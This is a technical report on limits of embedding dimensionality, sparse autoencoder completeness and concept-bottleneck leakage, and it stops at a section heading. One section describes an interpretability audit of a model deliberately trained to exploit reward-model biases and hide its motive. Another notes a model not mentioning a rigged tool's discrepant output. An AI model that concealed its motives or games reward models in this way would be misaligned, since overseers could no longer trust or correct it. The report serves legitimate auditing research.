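If the entries of a concept vector are the coefficients of a polynomial, the vector's dot product with the item at position t is the polynomial's value at t. To pick out k items, the polynomial has to be positive at their positions and negative at all the others. This requires at most two sign changes per item, or 2k in total, and a polynomial of degree 2k can change sign at any 2k points we choose.

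Suppose we want the items at positions 2 and 5. We put the sign changes at 1.5, 2.5, 4.5 and 5.5, which gives

−(t − 1.5)(t − 2.5)(t − 4.5)(t − 5.5).

Multiplying this out gives the concept vector (−92.8125, 136.5, −68.5, 14, −1), with these scores:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −11.8 | 2.2 | −2.8 | −2.8 | 2.2 | −11.8 |

Items at positions 7, 8 and beyond also score below zero, so the same five dimensions would work for a million items. Each of the other pairs has its own polynomial.

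Published accounts differ on the constant. Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026), in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, put the sign rank at no more than 2k + 1, and at exactly 2k + 1 if the table contains every group of k items from a collection of 3k + 1 or more. Weller and colleagues put it at 2k or less. The difference comes from the first entry of the item vectors, which is 1 for every item. Its coefficient raises or lowers all of a concept's scores equally, just as a threshold does. If each concept may have its own threshold, we can drop that entry and 2k dimensions are enough. The correct bound for the sign rank itself is 2k + 1. In the table of birds, for example, each concept applies to one bird, so k = 1, and the sign rank was 3.

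The collection can therefore be any size, but the number of dimensions limits the size of the groups. With exact arithmetic and a threshold for each concept, 4,096 dimensions are enough to pick out any group of up to 2,048 items, but some groups of 2,049 are impossible if the collection is large enough. This limit matters more for a concept like "animal", which applies to a large share of all photographs, than for search, where a query may have only a few relevant documents.

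### What the construction costs in precision

The positions on the line are just serial numbers, so the item vectors don't describe the items. The concept vector acts as a lookup table that stores its contents in the exact values of its entries. If we round 68.5 to 69 in the example, a change of less than 1%, the score of the fifth item drops from 2.2 to −10.3.

To compare the precision that different arrangements need, we can scale all vectors to length 1 and measure how far the scores stay from zero. The smallest such distance is the *margin*. For the concept in the example, it is about 0.00002. Bangachev and colleagues show that spacing n items evenly between −1 and 1 guarantees a margin of at least

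(2n)^(−2k) (2k)^(−1/4).

For pairs drawn from 1,000 items, this is 4 × 10^(−14). Weller and colleagues acknowledge that the construction needs infinite precision in general and is not feasible in practice.

No other arrangement can avoid the problem entirely. Weller and colleagues prove this with a packing argument. Two concepts with different members disagree about at least one item, which scores at least m with one concept and at most −m with the other, where m is the margin. The two concept vectors must therefore be at least 2m apart. Balls of radius m around all the concept vectors then don't overlap, and they all fit inside a ball of radius 1 + m. The volume of the large ball is (1 + 1/m)^d times that of a small one, so in d dimensions

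number of groupings ≤ (1 + 1/m)^d.

If d stays the same while the collection grows, the number of possible groups grows too, and the margin has to shrink.

Extra dimensions can prevent this. Bangachev and colleagues prove that even with unlimited dimensions, the best margin for all groups of k items is about 1/(2√k) when k is large but still a small part of the collection. The number of dimensions needed to approach this margin grows only logarithmically with the collection's size.

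| Dimensions | Margin for every group of k among n items |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 2k + 1 | None, because some groups are impossible |
| 2k + 1 | At least (2n)^(−2k) (2k)^(−1/4) |
| A constant times k log(n/k) | Within a constant factor of the best possible |

The growth in the last row matches that of the joint search in compressed sensing, and one of the proofs relies on that theory. *Hierarchical Retrieval* (2025) gives a related construction whose number of dimensions grows in proportion to the largest number of relevant documents per query and does not depend on the number of queries.

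Vectors with larger margins can also be stored at lower precision. Bangachev and colleagues show that log₂(1 + 8/m) bits per dimension are enough to keep half of a margin m. This is about 7 bits for a margin of 0.05, the largest possible margin for groups of 100, and about 47 bits for the margin of 4 × 10^(−14).

Whether some number of dimensions can express a set of concepts therefore depends on the precision of the numbers and the kind of reader. Five dimensions are enough to express every pair from 1,000 items if the reader takes dot products and the numbers are precise enough. One dimension is enough if the reader can look up a serial number in a table.

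### Vectors optimised on the test data

Weller and colleagues also tested how many groupings training can produce in practice. They gave every document and query its own vector, without using text or a language model, and adjusted the vectors directly on the test data. Each pair of documents had its own query, for which those two documents had to rank above all others. They added documents until training no longer produced vectors that got every query right.

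| Dimensions | Documents at which training failed |
|---|---|
| 4 | 10 |
| 10 | 36 |
| 20 | 120 |
| 30 | 261 |
| 45 | 626 |

A cubic curve fits these results closely. Weller and colleagues extrapolate from it and expect even the best possible embedding model to fail at about 4 million documents with 1,024 dimensions and 250 million with 4,096. The larger of these dimension counts is about 90 times the largest they tested.

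The polynomial construction shows that four dimensions are enough for pairs from any number of documents, so a failure at ten documents can't be due to geometry alone. Much of the explanation seems to be how the vectors were trained. Bangachev and colleagues repeated the experiment with 20 to 240 documents and compared two training objectives. The first, InfoNCE, which Weller and colleagues also used, rewards a high score for each relevant document relative to all the documents, so raising the score of one relevant document reduces the reward for the other. Training with InfoNCE required more dimensions as documents were added. The second, the sigmoid loss, treats every combination of a query and a document as a separate yes/no question. Training with it required close to five dimensions, the minimum for a threshold of zero, almost regardless of the number of documents.

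Weller and colleagues mention a similar result for the sigmoid loss, but reply that InfoNCE performed best in their own experiments and optimizes for the widest possible margin. They add that the difference leaves open questions about what models can learn. But in Bangachev and colleagues' experiments, the sigmoid loss also produced wider margins. The cubic curve therefore describes one training method rather than a limit on all embedding models.

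### The LIMIT dataset

To test real models, Weller and colleagues built a dataset called LIMIT. It contains 50,000 short documents, each listing fewer than 50 things that an invented person likes. The 1,000 queries have the form "Who likes quokkas?", and each has exactly two correct documents. All the correct documents come from a set of 46, which can be paired in 1,035 ways, so the queries cover nearly every pair. A smaller version of the dataset contains only these 46 documents.

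The table shows the share of correct documents that each system ranked in its top 100 results on the full version and its top two on the small version. A multi-vector system keeps several vectors per text instead of one.

| System | Type | Full version, first 100 | Small version, first 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promptriever | Single vector | 18.9% | 54.3% |
| Gemini Embeddings | Single vector | 10.0% | 33.7% |
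| Qwen3 Embedding | Single vector | 4.8% | 19.0% |
| GTE-ModernColBERT | Multi-vector | 54.8% | 83.5% |
| BM25 | Word matching | 93.6% | 97.8% |

Promptriever did best of the six single-vector models tested. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model, answered all 1,000 queries correctly when given them together with the 46 documents. The texts therefore contain enough information to answer every query, and a more powerful model can use it.

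Weller and colleagues attribute BM25's success to its high dimensionality, effectively one dimension per word. But the queries also use the same words as the documents, which makes the task ideal for word matching. When Weller and colleagues replaced the items in the small version's documents with synonyms, BM25's score fell by more than 89% and Qwen3's by 39%. BM25 then did worse than most of the single-vector models, even though it still had a dimension for every word.

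The evidence that the single-vector models fail because they have too few dimensions is weak. Their scores fall when Weller and colleagues shorten the vectors. For example, cutting GritLM's vectors from 4,096 entries to 32 lowers its score on the small version from 38.4% to 7.8%. But shortening a vector also discards the information in the removed entries, and not all of the models were trained to work with shortened vectors.

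Two other results suggest that there are enough dimensions to represent these groupings. Directly optimised vectors could represent the small version in 12 dimensions. When Weller and colleagues trained a real embedding model on the test queries, a version with 32 dimensions ranked 98.4% of the correct documents in the first ten. Training on similar queries about other items never raised this figure above 2.8%. The model could memorise a suitable arrangement for particular items, but it did not learn to produce one for new items.

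Weller and colleagues agree that the results on the small version point to other weaknesses in the models. *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard Even When Vector Retrieval Is Geometrically Easy* (2026) cites two later analyses that found geometry is not the main source of difficulty in LIMIT. The paper also proves that learning to turn queries into vectors can be hard even when good vectors exist. The proof covers learners that use only aggregate statistics of the training data. Under certain conditions, these learners include the gradient-based methods used to train neural networks.

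### Which relation tables are easy

Badreddine and colleagues study similar limits for knowledge graphs, which are databases of facts such as (Darwin, born in, Shrewsbury). A model completes a query such as (Darwin, born in, ?) by scoring every possible answer. In the table for a knowledge graph, each row is a query and each column is a possible answer.

Like the polynomial construction, their bound depends on how often the sign changes along a row. If some ordering of the columns leaves at most s sign changes in every row, s + 1 dimensions are enough. A query with c correct answers has at most 2c sign changes in any ordering, so relations with few answers per query need few dimensions. Each person has one birthplace, so three dimensions are enough for a table of birthplaces, however many places it includes.

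A relation can also need few dimensions when its queries have many correct answers. A query for the citizens of a country may have millions, but if everyone has one citizenship, we can order people by country and each row changes sign at most twice. If the database also records employers, the same ordering has to work for both relations, and a company's employees may be scattered across many countries. The bound is high when the sets of correct answers overlap so that no single ordering keeps each set together. A high bound doesn't prove that a table needs many dimensions, because a better construction might exist.

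The number of dimensions needed also depends on how the scores are used. For n people with n different birthplaces, two dimensions are enough to rank every correct answer first, and three are enough to give only the correct answer a positive score. A model that outputs exact probabilities would need to give every correct answer the same high score and every wrong answer the same low score, which Badreddine and colleagues prove takes at least n − 1 dimensions. They replaced the final layer of several models, which computes the scores as dot products, with a nonlinear one. This improved both the rankings and the fit of the probabilities on large, densely connected graphs, and required far fewer extra parameters than adding dimensions.

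## Whether learned dictionaries supply a complete set of concepts

Even with enough dimensions, an encoding can fail because the person who chose its concepts left some out. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is meant to avoid this by learning a dictionary of concepts from a neural network's activations. In 2023 Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic conjectured that a large enough SAE might find a network's "true features". If they were right, researchers could get a complete set of basis concepts for a network by training one that large.

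### How an SAE encodes and rebuilds an activation

An SAE is a small network with two parts. The encoder turns an activation x into a code f, and the decoder turns the code into a rebuilt activation x̂:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The calculation has four steps:

1. The encoder takes the dot product of x with a separate reading vector for each dictionary entry. The reading vectors are the rows of W_enc.
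2. It adds a constant, called the bias, to each result.
3. The ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. In a trained SAE, this leaves all but a few entries at zero.
4. The decoder multiplies each concept vector, a column of W_dec, by its amount in the code. It then adds up the results and a constant vector, b_dec.

Suppose the earlier dictionary of red (1, 0), round (0, 1) and metal (0.8, 0.6) has reading vectors five times as long as its concept vectors, every bias is −4, and b_dec is zero. The activation (1, 0) gives dot products of 5, 0 and 4. Adding the bias gives 1, −4 and 0, so the code is (1, 0, 0) and the decoder returns (1, 0) exactly. Something red and round has the activation (1, 1), which gives the code (1, 1, 3). The decoder then returns (3.4, 2.8) instead of (1, 1), because the encoder has wrongly given metal a value of 3.

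Training adjusts all the vectors and constants to reduce the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ).

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the *sparsity penalty*, which pushes the SAE to use few entries in small amounts, and λ sets its weight. In the example, the loss is λ for (1, 0) and 9 + 5λ for (1, 1). The concept vectors must have length 1, because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by making the vectors longer and the amounts smaller. Some newer designs drop the penalty and keep only the k largest amounts.

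The loss contains nothing about meaning, so the entries have no names at first. Researchers usually name an entry by looking at the passages where it is most active, or by asking a language model to do so. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) checked such names by having the language model Llama 3.1 describe an entry from its most active examples, then predict from the description alone whether the entry would be active on other passages. Names based on the most active examples are a good guide to what an entry responds to, but they give little information about the cases it misses.

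### Bigger dictionaries

Bricken and colleagues noticed that entries split as the dictionary grew. One entry responded to base64, a way of writing computer data as text. A larger SAE had three entries in its place, for letters, digits and encoded plain text. This *feature splitting* would be compatible with the conjecture if the splitting eventually stopped at a finest level.

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues tested the conjecture more directly in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025). They call a set of concepts *canonical* if it is unique, complete and made of units that cannot be broken down further. They trained most of their SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 Small, an early language model whose activations have 768 entries. The dictionaries ranged from 768 to 98,304 concept vectors.

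One test of completeness added entries from a 1,536-entry sparse autoencoder (SAE) to a 768-entry SAE, one at a time. The reconstruction improves if an added entry carries information that the smaller SAE lacks, and gets worse if the smaller SAE already has that information, because the reconstruction then includes it twice. Additions tended to help when their cosine similarity with every vector in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7. The larger dictionary had 657 entries below that threshold, or 43% of its total.

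One of these entries responds to the phrase "make sure", and the nearest vectors in the small dictionary have a similarity of only about 0.3 with it. On text where this entry is active, the small SAE's squared error is 0.59 higher than on other text, compared with 0.29 for the larger SAE. Leask and colleagues repeated the comparison for each doubling up to 12,288 entries and found new information every time. Dictionaries might stop adding information at some much larger size, but nothing in these results suggests that 12,288 entries is close to it.

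Larger dictionaries also contain entries that combine concepts from smaller ones, and the sparsity penalty encourages this. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes by perpendicular vectors of length 1. A dictionary with six entries rebuilds a blue square from one unit of "blue" and one unit of "square", for a penalty of 2λ. A dictionary with nine entries can have a single vector for "blue square". Since that vector also has length 1, the SAE needs √2 units of it, for a penalty of 1.41λ. Both dictionaries rebuild the activation perfectly, so the larger one has a lower loss, although it expresses nothing new.

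Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the 49,152 concept vectors of one of their dictionaries to find out how far real entries break down into parts. The second SAE had 2,304 entries and used about four of them for each vector. It rebuilt the vector for Albert Einstein from entries that included ones for scientists, famous people, German, astronomy and words starting with a capital E. The researchers gave the language model GPT-4o-mini descriptions of the parts and asked it which of five concept vectors the parts belonged to. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

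This test is fairly easy because the four wrong options were random. "Scientist", "German" and "famous" are enough to distinguish Einstein from rugby, but not from Max Planck. The second SAE also explained only 55% of the variance in the concept vectors. The experiment is therefore good evidence that many entries share parts, but weaker evidence that an entry like "Einstein" consists only of its parts. As with the elephant and its attributes, decomposing a vector also doesn't show which level the network uses.

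The remaining requirement is uniqueness. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that SAEs trained on the same data learn different features. If two equally good dictionaries contain different features, at most one of them can be the network's own list of concepts, and the loss provides no basis for choosing between them.

Leask and colleagues concluded that no single dictionary size is right for every purpose. This seems well supported within the range they studied, which included only two language models and no very large SAEs. Later work has not removed the difficulty. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports that SAEs contain hidden redundancy and entries that respond to several unrelated concepts.

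### General concepts with unexpected exceptions

When an entry splits cleanly, each new entry still has a sensible meaning. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a problem that is harder to notice. An entry can appear to stand for a general concept but stay at zero in some cases where the concept applies, because a more specific entry has absorbed the concept in those cases.

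Chanin and colleagues first produced *absorption* in a toy model with four features in perpendicular directions. Feature A was active 25% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time. When the features were independent, an SAE with four entries recovered all four. They then changed the data so that feature B was active only when A was, just as the word "short" always starts with S.

| Features present | Code we would want | Code the SAE learned |
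|---|---|---|
| A alone | A | A |
| A and B | A and B | One entry with the vector A + B |

The learned code still rebuilds every activation perfectly. The code we would want uses an average of 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30 entries for A and B, while the learned code uses 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25, because A's own entry is now inactive whenever B is present. Chanin and colleagues also prove that absorption lowers the loss in this setting, so training favors it.

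They then looked for absorption in Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, using a public collection of SAEs called Gemma Scope. The task was to identify the first letter of a word from its activation. A linear classifier did this better than any single entry in any of the SAEs.

In one SAE, entry 6510 appears to mean "starts with S". It scores 0.81 out of 1 on a measure that combines how often it is right when active with how many S words it activates on. But it is inactive on "short", where entry 1085 is active instead. Entry 1085's vector has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the classifier's S direction, about a fifth of entry 6510's. It still contributes a similar amount of the S direction, because it is about five times as active on "short" as entry 6510 is on other S words.

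Setting entry 1085 to zero made the model much less likely to output that "short" starts with S. After Chanin and colleagues removed the S direction from the entry's vector, setting the entry to zero no longer had a significant effect. The information about the first letter was therefore in an entry that would ordinarily be labelled "short".

They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. It was more common in larger dictionaries and in those that used fewer entries at a time. Their measure probably misses many cases, since it counts only those where the main entry is completely inactive and one other entry has by far the largest effect.

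Absorption doesn't reduce the information in the code, so reconstruction scores can't reveal it. But it makes the code a worse description, because a reader who relies on the entries' names will get some cases wrong. For example, someone who used an entry labelled "deception" to detect deception would miss the cases that more specific entries had absorbed, and would not know in advance which cases those were.

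### Concepts that need several dimensions

Each SAE entry is a single direction, but some concepts need more than one, such as the days of the week in models that arrange them in a circle. Suppose the seven days are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1. A dictionary with one vector per day can rebuild every day perfectly, using one active entry each time. But the codes for Monday and Tuesday then differ in the same way as the codes for Monday and Friday. The order of the days appears only when we compare the dictionary vectors. Neighbouring days have a dot product of 0.62, and days three steps apart have a dot product of −0.90.

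When a quantity is continuous, a growing dictionary can also keep improving its reconstruction by covering the same values more finely, without finding any new concept. For example, if an activation can lie anywhere on a circle and the SAE uses one of n evenly spaced vectors at a time, the error is at most sin²(π/n) of the activation's squared length. This is about 15% with 8 vectors, 4% with 16 and 0.2% with 64. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) studies how SAEs grow when features form continuous shapes like this.

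One response is to let a concept be a subspace instead of a single direction. Vielhaben, Blücher and Strodthoff (2023) did this in *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* for a network that classifies photographs. They grouped activations that lie near a common subspace and treated each subspace as one concept. Because the network's last step is a linear classifier, they measured completeness as the share of the squared length of the classifier's weight vector that lies in the span of the concepts.

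They compared this method with principal component analysis, which finds single perpendicular directions. The figures are averages over ten classes, using enough concepts to reach 50% completeness.

| Method | Concepts needed | Dimensions per concept |
|---|---|---|
| Single directions | 146.7 | 1 |
| Subspaces | 4.8 | 44.2 |

Equal completeness therefore required about 30 times as many one-dimensional concepts as multi-dimensional ones. But 4.8 subspaces of 44.2 dimensions add up to about 212 dimensions, which is more than the number of single directions used. The method reduces the number of names but not the amount of numerical information. A reader who learns only that the "dog's head" subspace is active still needs about 44 numbers to locate the activation within it.

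Vielhaben and colleagues acknowledge that a single concept covering the whole space would be complete but useless. They argue for a middle course because another version of their method needed only 2.7 concepts, but they were broad and hard to tell apart. Counting concepts is a fair way to compare the lengths of two explanations, but it doesn't measure how much each concept explains to a reader.

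### The part that SAEs fail to rebuild

No SAE rebuilds activations perfectly. Leo Gao and colleagues found in 2024 that the error falls as the dictionary grows but levels off above zero. Engels and colleagues used public SAEs for three language models to study what the remaining error contains.

For each activation x, the error is e = x − x̂. If e were random noise, x would not help predict it. Engels and colleagues fitted a linear map from x to e on 150,000 activations and tested it on 97,000 others. The map explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE. They could usually predict the squared length of the error from x more accurately, explaining 70% to 95% of its variance. Larger SAEs mostly had large errors on the same words as smaller ones.

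The linear part of the error is the part that the map predicts, and the nonlinear part is the rest. In the middle layers of two Gemma models, the linear part shrank as the dictionary grew, while the nonlinear part stayed about the same at a fixed level of sparsity. This suggests that the concepts a larger dictionary would add are in the linear part, and that the nonlinear part may not be a sum of concept vectors.

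Training a new SAE on each part gave some support for this. The SAE trained on the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part, and its entries were about 5 percentage points less interpretable. These differences are small, so the nonlinear part may still contain some ordinary concepts. The nonlinear part also shrank a little in some other layers as the dictionary grew.

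A better encoder doesn't seem to remove much of an SAE's error. Vompa's argument about step-by-step reading methods suggests that an SAE's dictionary might contain the right vectors while its simple encoder finds the wrong amount of each. Engels and colleagues kept the dictionaries fixed and replaced the encoder with gradient pursuit, one such step-by-step method. This reduced the unexplained variance by 3% to 5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged.

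The network also uses what the SAE misses, though nobody can yet say what most of it means. When Engels and colleagues replaced a model's activations with the SAE's reconstructions, its next-word predictions got worse. Adding either part of the error back improved the predictions roughly in proportion to that part's size.

### Steering vectors

An SAE can also mislead when applied to a vector that is not an activation, such as a *steering vector*, which researchers add to activations to change a model's behaviour. They often compute it, like a concept vector, as the difference between average activations with and without the behaviour. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, found two reasons why a steering vector's SAE code can mislead us about which concepts the vector contains.

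They used 340 pairs of prompts to build a steering vector for corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, in Gemma 2 2B. They then used an SAE to encode this vector and a vector of zeros, which contains no concepts. The table lists the five most active entries for each vector, with their activations in brackets.

| Corrigibility vector | Vector of zeros |
|---|---|
| 4888 (95.0) | 4888 (89.1) |
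| 15603 (36.3) | 15603 (35.9) |
| 12695 (22.6) | 7589 (19.8) |
| 7589 (18.9) | 15471 (11.8) |
| 2350 (11.4) | 2350 (10.7) |

Four of the five entries are the same, so most of this "explanation" of corrigibility comes from the encoder's biases. Ordinary activations share a large component whatever the text, and the biases cancel it out. Subtraction removes that component from a steering vector, but the biases remain. Making the steering vector longer doesn't solve the problem because it doesn't bring the component back.

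The other reason is that a steering vector can add or reduce a concept, but SAE amounts cannot be negative. Of the entries active on the prompts, 51.2% were more active on prompts without the behaviour. The steering vector should contain negative amounts of these entries, but the SAE sets them to zero.

An SAE can also wrongly encode a negative amount of one entry as a positive amount of another. Entries 14004 and 3517 have a cosine similarity of −0.82, so subtracting one unit of 14004 raises the dot product with 3517 by 0.82. The SAE's decomposition of the steering vector therefore included 3517, although that entry was rarely active on either kind of prompt.

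Mayne and colleagues proposed encoding the two prompts in each pair separately and then subtracting the codes. This gives the SAE only ordinary activations and allows negative amounts, but it adds the reconstruction errors of two activations. They left testing it to future work. Both faults come from how the encoder processes the vector, so they don't show that the dictionary lacks the concepts needed to describe corrigibility.

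### A missing concept in a 2026 audit

A more recent test shows how an incomplete dictionary can matter in practice. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) asked an AI agent to investigate a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive. Other researchers at Anthropic had trained this version to exploit the biases of reward models, which score answers during training. Those researchers had invented 52 such biases, including a preference for recipes with chocolate, and described them in some of the model's training texts. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of them and conceal why.

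The agent had to find the root cause, which was that the model knew its odd habits exploited documented biases of reward models. The SAE evidence in its reports pointed to individual biases, for example through a dictionary entry for chocolate in recipes, but not to the concept of reward-model bias itself. Access to the SAE did not reliably improve the agent's success rate in any version of the test. Agents with a natural language autoencoder, which describes activations in free text, could find the root cause even without access to the model's training data.

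Specific entries may have been active without the general one because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained the SAE on general text that didn't include the documents about the invented biases. Absorption could produce the same pattern, but the missing training data is a simpler explanation. In earlier work by Bricken and colleagues, agents succeeded with an SAE trained on the audited model's own data and failed with one trained without those documents. The natural language autoencoder also had an advantage because it started as a copy of the audited model, which had already learned from the documents.

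The result therefore shows that an SAE can lack the one concept that matters if that concept is rare in its training text, but not that an SAE could never learn an entry for reward-model bias. This dependence on training text is a serious limitation for an audit, because an auditor who doesn't know what a model is hiding also doesn't know which texts to include.

### Usefulness without completeness

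Many researchers who use SAEs would accept most of this but reply that a dictionary can be useful without being unique or complete. Leask and colleagues also take this view, and recommend trying several dictionary sizes and keeping the one that works best for the task.

The paper on natural language autoencoders also gives a good recent example of an SAE being useful. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491 and told it to use a code tool, which they had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. To find out why, they traced how SAE entries affected the answer. An entry for "ends in 91" was already active while the model read the problem, and it influenced the answer more than the entry for "ends in 92" at the tool's output. The model had apparently worked out the answer before it called the tool. This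 explanation uses only a few dictionary entries, so it doesn't depend much on whether the dictionary is complete.

The success of Bricken and colleagues' auditing agents is another positive result, although it depended on access to the right training data. SAEs also need only a few simple operations per activation, so they are better suited than natural language autoencoders to searching large amounts of text for something unexpected. A natural language autoencoder generates about 500 tokens (words or word fragments) for each activation, which makes it impractical to apply to every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

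The reply works best when researchers use an SAE to find concepts and then check with another method that the model uses them. It is much weaker when they want to show that a concept is absent. If an entry for "ends in 91" is active, they can test it by changing the activation and checking how the answer changes. If the entry is inactive, the concept might be absent, a more specific entry might have absorbed it, or it might be in the part of the activation that the SAE failed to reconstruct. If the dictionary has no entry for the concept, as in the audit, researchers don't even have an inactive entry to investigate.

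## Extra information carried in graded concept scores

A concept bottleneck model can use information about a concept it has no score for, because the exact values of its other scores can carry that information. Training encourages this leakage when it rewards correct predictions as well as correct concepts.

### How the answer gets into the decimals

Suppose the answer is "yes" whenever concept c₁ or concept c₂ is present. Each is present half the time, independently of the other, but the model's list contains only c₁. If c₁ is present, the answer is always "yes". If it is absent, the answer depends on c₂, so a model that knows only c₁ can be right at most 75% of the time. A graded score for c₁ lets the model do better:

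| c₁ | c₂ | Answer | Score for c₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | Absent | No | 0.1 |
| Absent | Present | Yes | 0.4 |
| Present | Either | Yes | 0.9 |

Rounding this score to 0 or 1 always gives the correct value of c₁. If the classifier instead uses a threshold of 0.25, it gets every answer right. The difference between 0.1 and 0.4 shows only whether c₂ is present.

Joint training, in which both halves of the model learn together, favours such scores. It minimises

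λ × (concept loss) + (answer loss),

where λ sets the weight of the concepts. Each loss is usually −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the truth. Scoring an absent concept at 0.4 instead of 0.1 adds 0.41 to the concept loss. This happens on a quarter of the inputs, so the average cost is 0.10. Without the extra information, the model can do no better than a 50% guess when c₁ is absent. This costs 0.69 on half the inputs, or 0.35 on average. A classifier that turns the scores 0.1 and 0.4 into confident answers avoids nearly all of that cost, so leakage lowers the total loss unless λ is above about 3.4.

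A larger λ mostly makes the gap between the scores smaller. Scores of 0.01 and 0.02 would also separate the two cases if the classifier multiplied them by a large enough weight, and they would lower the loss for any λ up to about 137. In real models, noise makes such small gaps hard to use. Parisini and colleagues found that leakage fell as they raised λ but levelled off above zero. When λ was very high, models sometimes learned the answers poorly or leaked more again.

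Leakage also occurs when the list is complete. In a synthetic example, Parisini and colleagues used the same rule, "c₁ or c₂", but gave the model both concepts. Each input was a list of numbers computed from hidden quantities, and each concept recorded whether one of those quantities was positive. They then plotted the scores for c₁ in three models:

- The hard model learned the concepts separately from the answer and rounded its scores before passing them on. Before rounding, nearly all the scores formed two groups, one for each value of c₁. The rest were near 0.5, on inputs the model was unsure about.
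- In a soft model with λ = 1, which passed on its scores unrounded, the scores for c₁ also varied with c₂ and with the answer.
- In a soft model with λ = 0.01, the scores were distributed more like the answer than like c₁.

The hard model and the soft model with λ = 1 were about equally accurate on c₁, so measuring concept accuracy would not have revealed the difference.

### Leakage about the answer and about other concepts

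Parisini and colleagues distinguish two kinds of leakage. A concept's score can carry more information than the concept's true value does, either about the answer or about other concepts. In the table above, the score for c₁ leaks in both ways. It carries all 0.81 bits of information about the answer, while the true value of c₁ carries 0.31. It also carries half a bit about c₂, while the true value carries none because the two concepts are independent.

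A score can carry extra information about another concept without carrying any about the answer, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose the score were 0.1 whenever c₁ was absent, 0.8 when only c₁ was present and 0.95 when both were. It would carry half a bit about c₂ but nothing extra about the answer, because the answer is "yes" in both of the last two cases. In the cancer example from the start of the report, the tumour grade score carries extra information about the treatment because it records whether the cancer has spread, which is not one of the listed concepts.

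Leakage about the answer seems to do more harm than leakage about other concepts. In all eight datasets that Parisini and colleagues tested, models with more leakage about the answer lost more accuracy when the researchers replaced the models' concept scores with the true values. The link was usually weaker for leakage about other concepts. That kind of leakage can even help, since a mistake about one concept matters less if other scores repeat the information.

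A classifier that is too simple for the task also encourages leakage. No linear classifier can compute "both or neither" from two hard scores, as the earlier example with black wings showed. It can do so from graded scores that are still correct when rounded:

| Concepts present | First score | Second score | First minus second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| First only | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
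| Second only | 0.0 | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| Both | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The rule "yes if the difference exceeds 0.3" gives the right answer in every row. The concept half of the model has done the calculation that the classifier could not do. When Parisini and colleagues changed their tasks so that a linear classifier could no longer solve them, leakage rose in 7 of 9 comparisons. When they removed concepts from the list, leakage rose in 14 of 15 comparisons.

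### Leakage without joint training

Early work attributed the extra information in concept scores to joint training, in which a model learns to predict the concepts and the answer together. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu et al., 2021) showed that the scores hold more information than the concepts, and suggested training the concept predictor without reference to the answer. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark et al., 2021) found that the scores still carry extra information when the predictor is trained this way.

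Researchers trained a model only to predict whether an image of a handwritten digit "is a 4" or "is a 5". The images were half odd digits and half even, with every 4 and 5 left out, so the correct value of both concepts was 0 for every image. They then trained a second network to tell odd digits from even ones using only the model's two concept scores. It was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A score depends on how far an image lies from the boundary the model has learned, and that distance varies with the shape of the digit.

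How much information leaks this way depends on the model's design. In another test with three invented concepts, a network given the true concepts reached 74.5% accuracy, while one given graded scores reached 95.9%. When Mahinpei and colleagues compressed the scores into the range from 0 to 1, accuracy fell to 89.5% with the same concepts. Parisini and colleagues point out that models using CLIP similarities as concept scores may leak information in the same way. Such leakage could explain part of the advantage of CLIP scores over annotators' answers in Yan and colleagues' experiments.

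Even hard (yes/no) scores can reveal a lot when there are many of them. Mahinpei and colleagues drew random flat boundaries through the space of digit images and recorded which side each image was on. With one of these yes/no labels, a network classified digits as odd or even with 55.76% accuracy, and with 100 labels, accuracy rose to 78.27%. With graded scores for the same 100 boundaries, it was 92.39%.

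Parisini and colleagues nevertheless hold that a hard model cannot leak by definition. The disagreement is partly about what "leak" means. Parisini and colleagues compare each score with the true value of its concept, and a hard score that is always correct contains nothing beyond that value. Mahinpei and colleagues are concerned with the combined information in many labels, which can be far more than the labels' names suggest. Hard scores can also carry extra information through their mistakes. If a model wrongly reports black wings mainly for one species of sparrow, the mistake is a clue to the species.

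### What a correction does

In the example where the list contains only c₁, suppose an input has a score of 0.4. A user sees that c₁ is absent and sets the score to 0. The user is right about c₁, but the edit changes the answer from a correct "yes" to a wrong "no" because it deletes the only information about c₂.

Parisini and colleagues found a large effect of this kind in two models trained on images of simple three-dimensional shapes. The models differed only in λ, and both got every concept and answer right. The researchers replaced all the scores with the true values, as a user who corrected every concept would. The model with λ = 0.1 did as well as a classifier trained on the true values. The model with λ = 0.01 was 67 percentage points less accurate than such a classifier, even though rounding its original scores would have given the same values.

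### Remedies and what they cost

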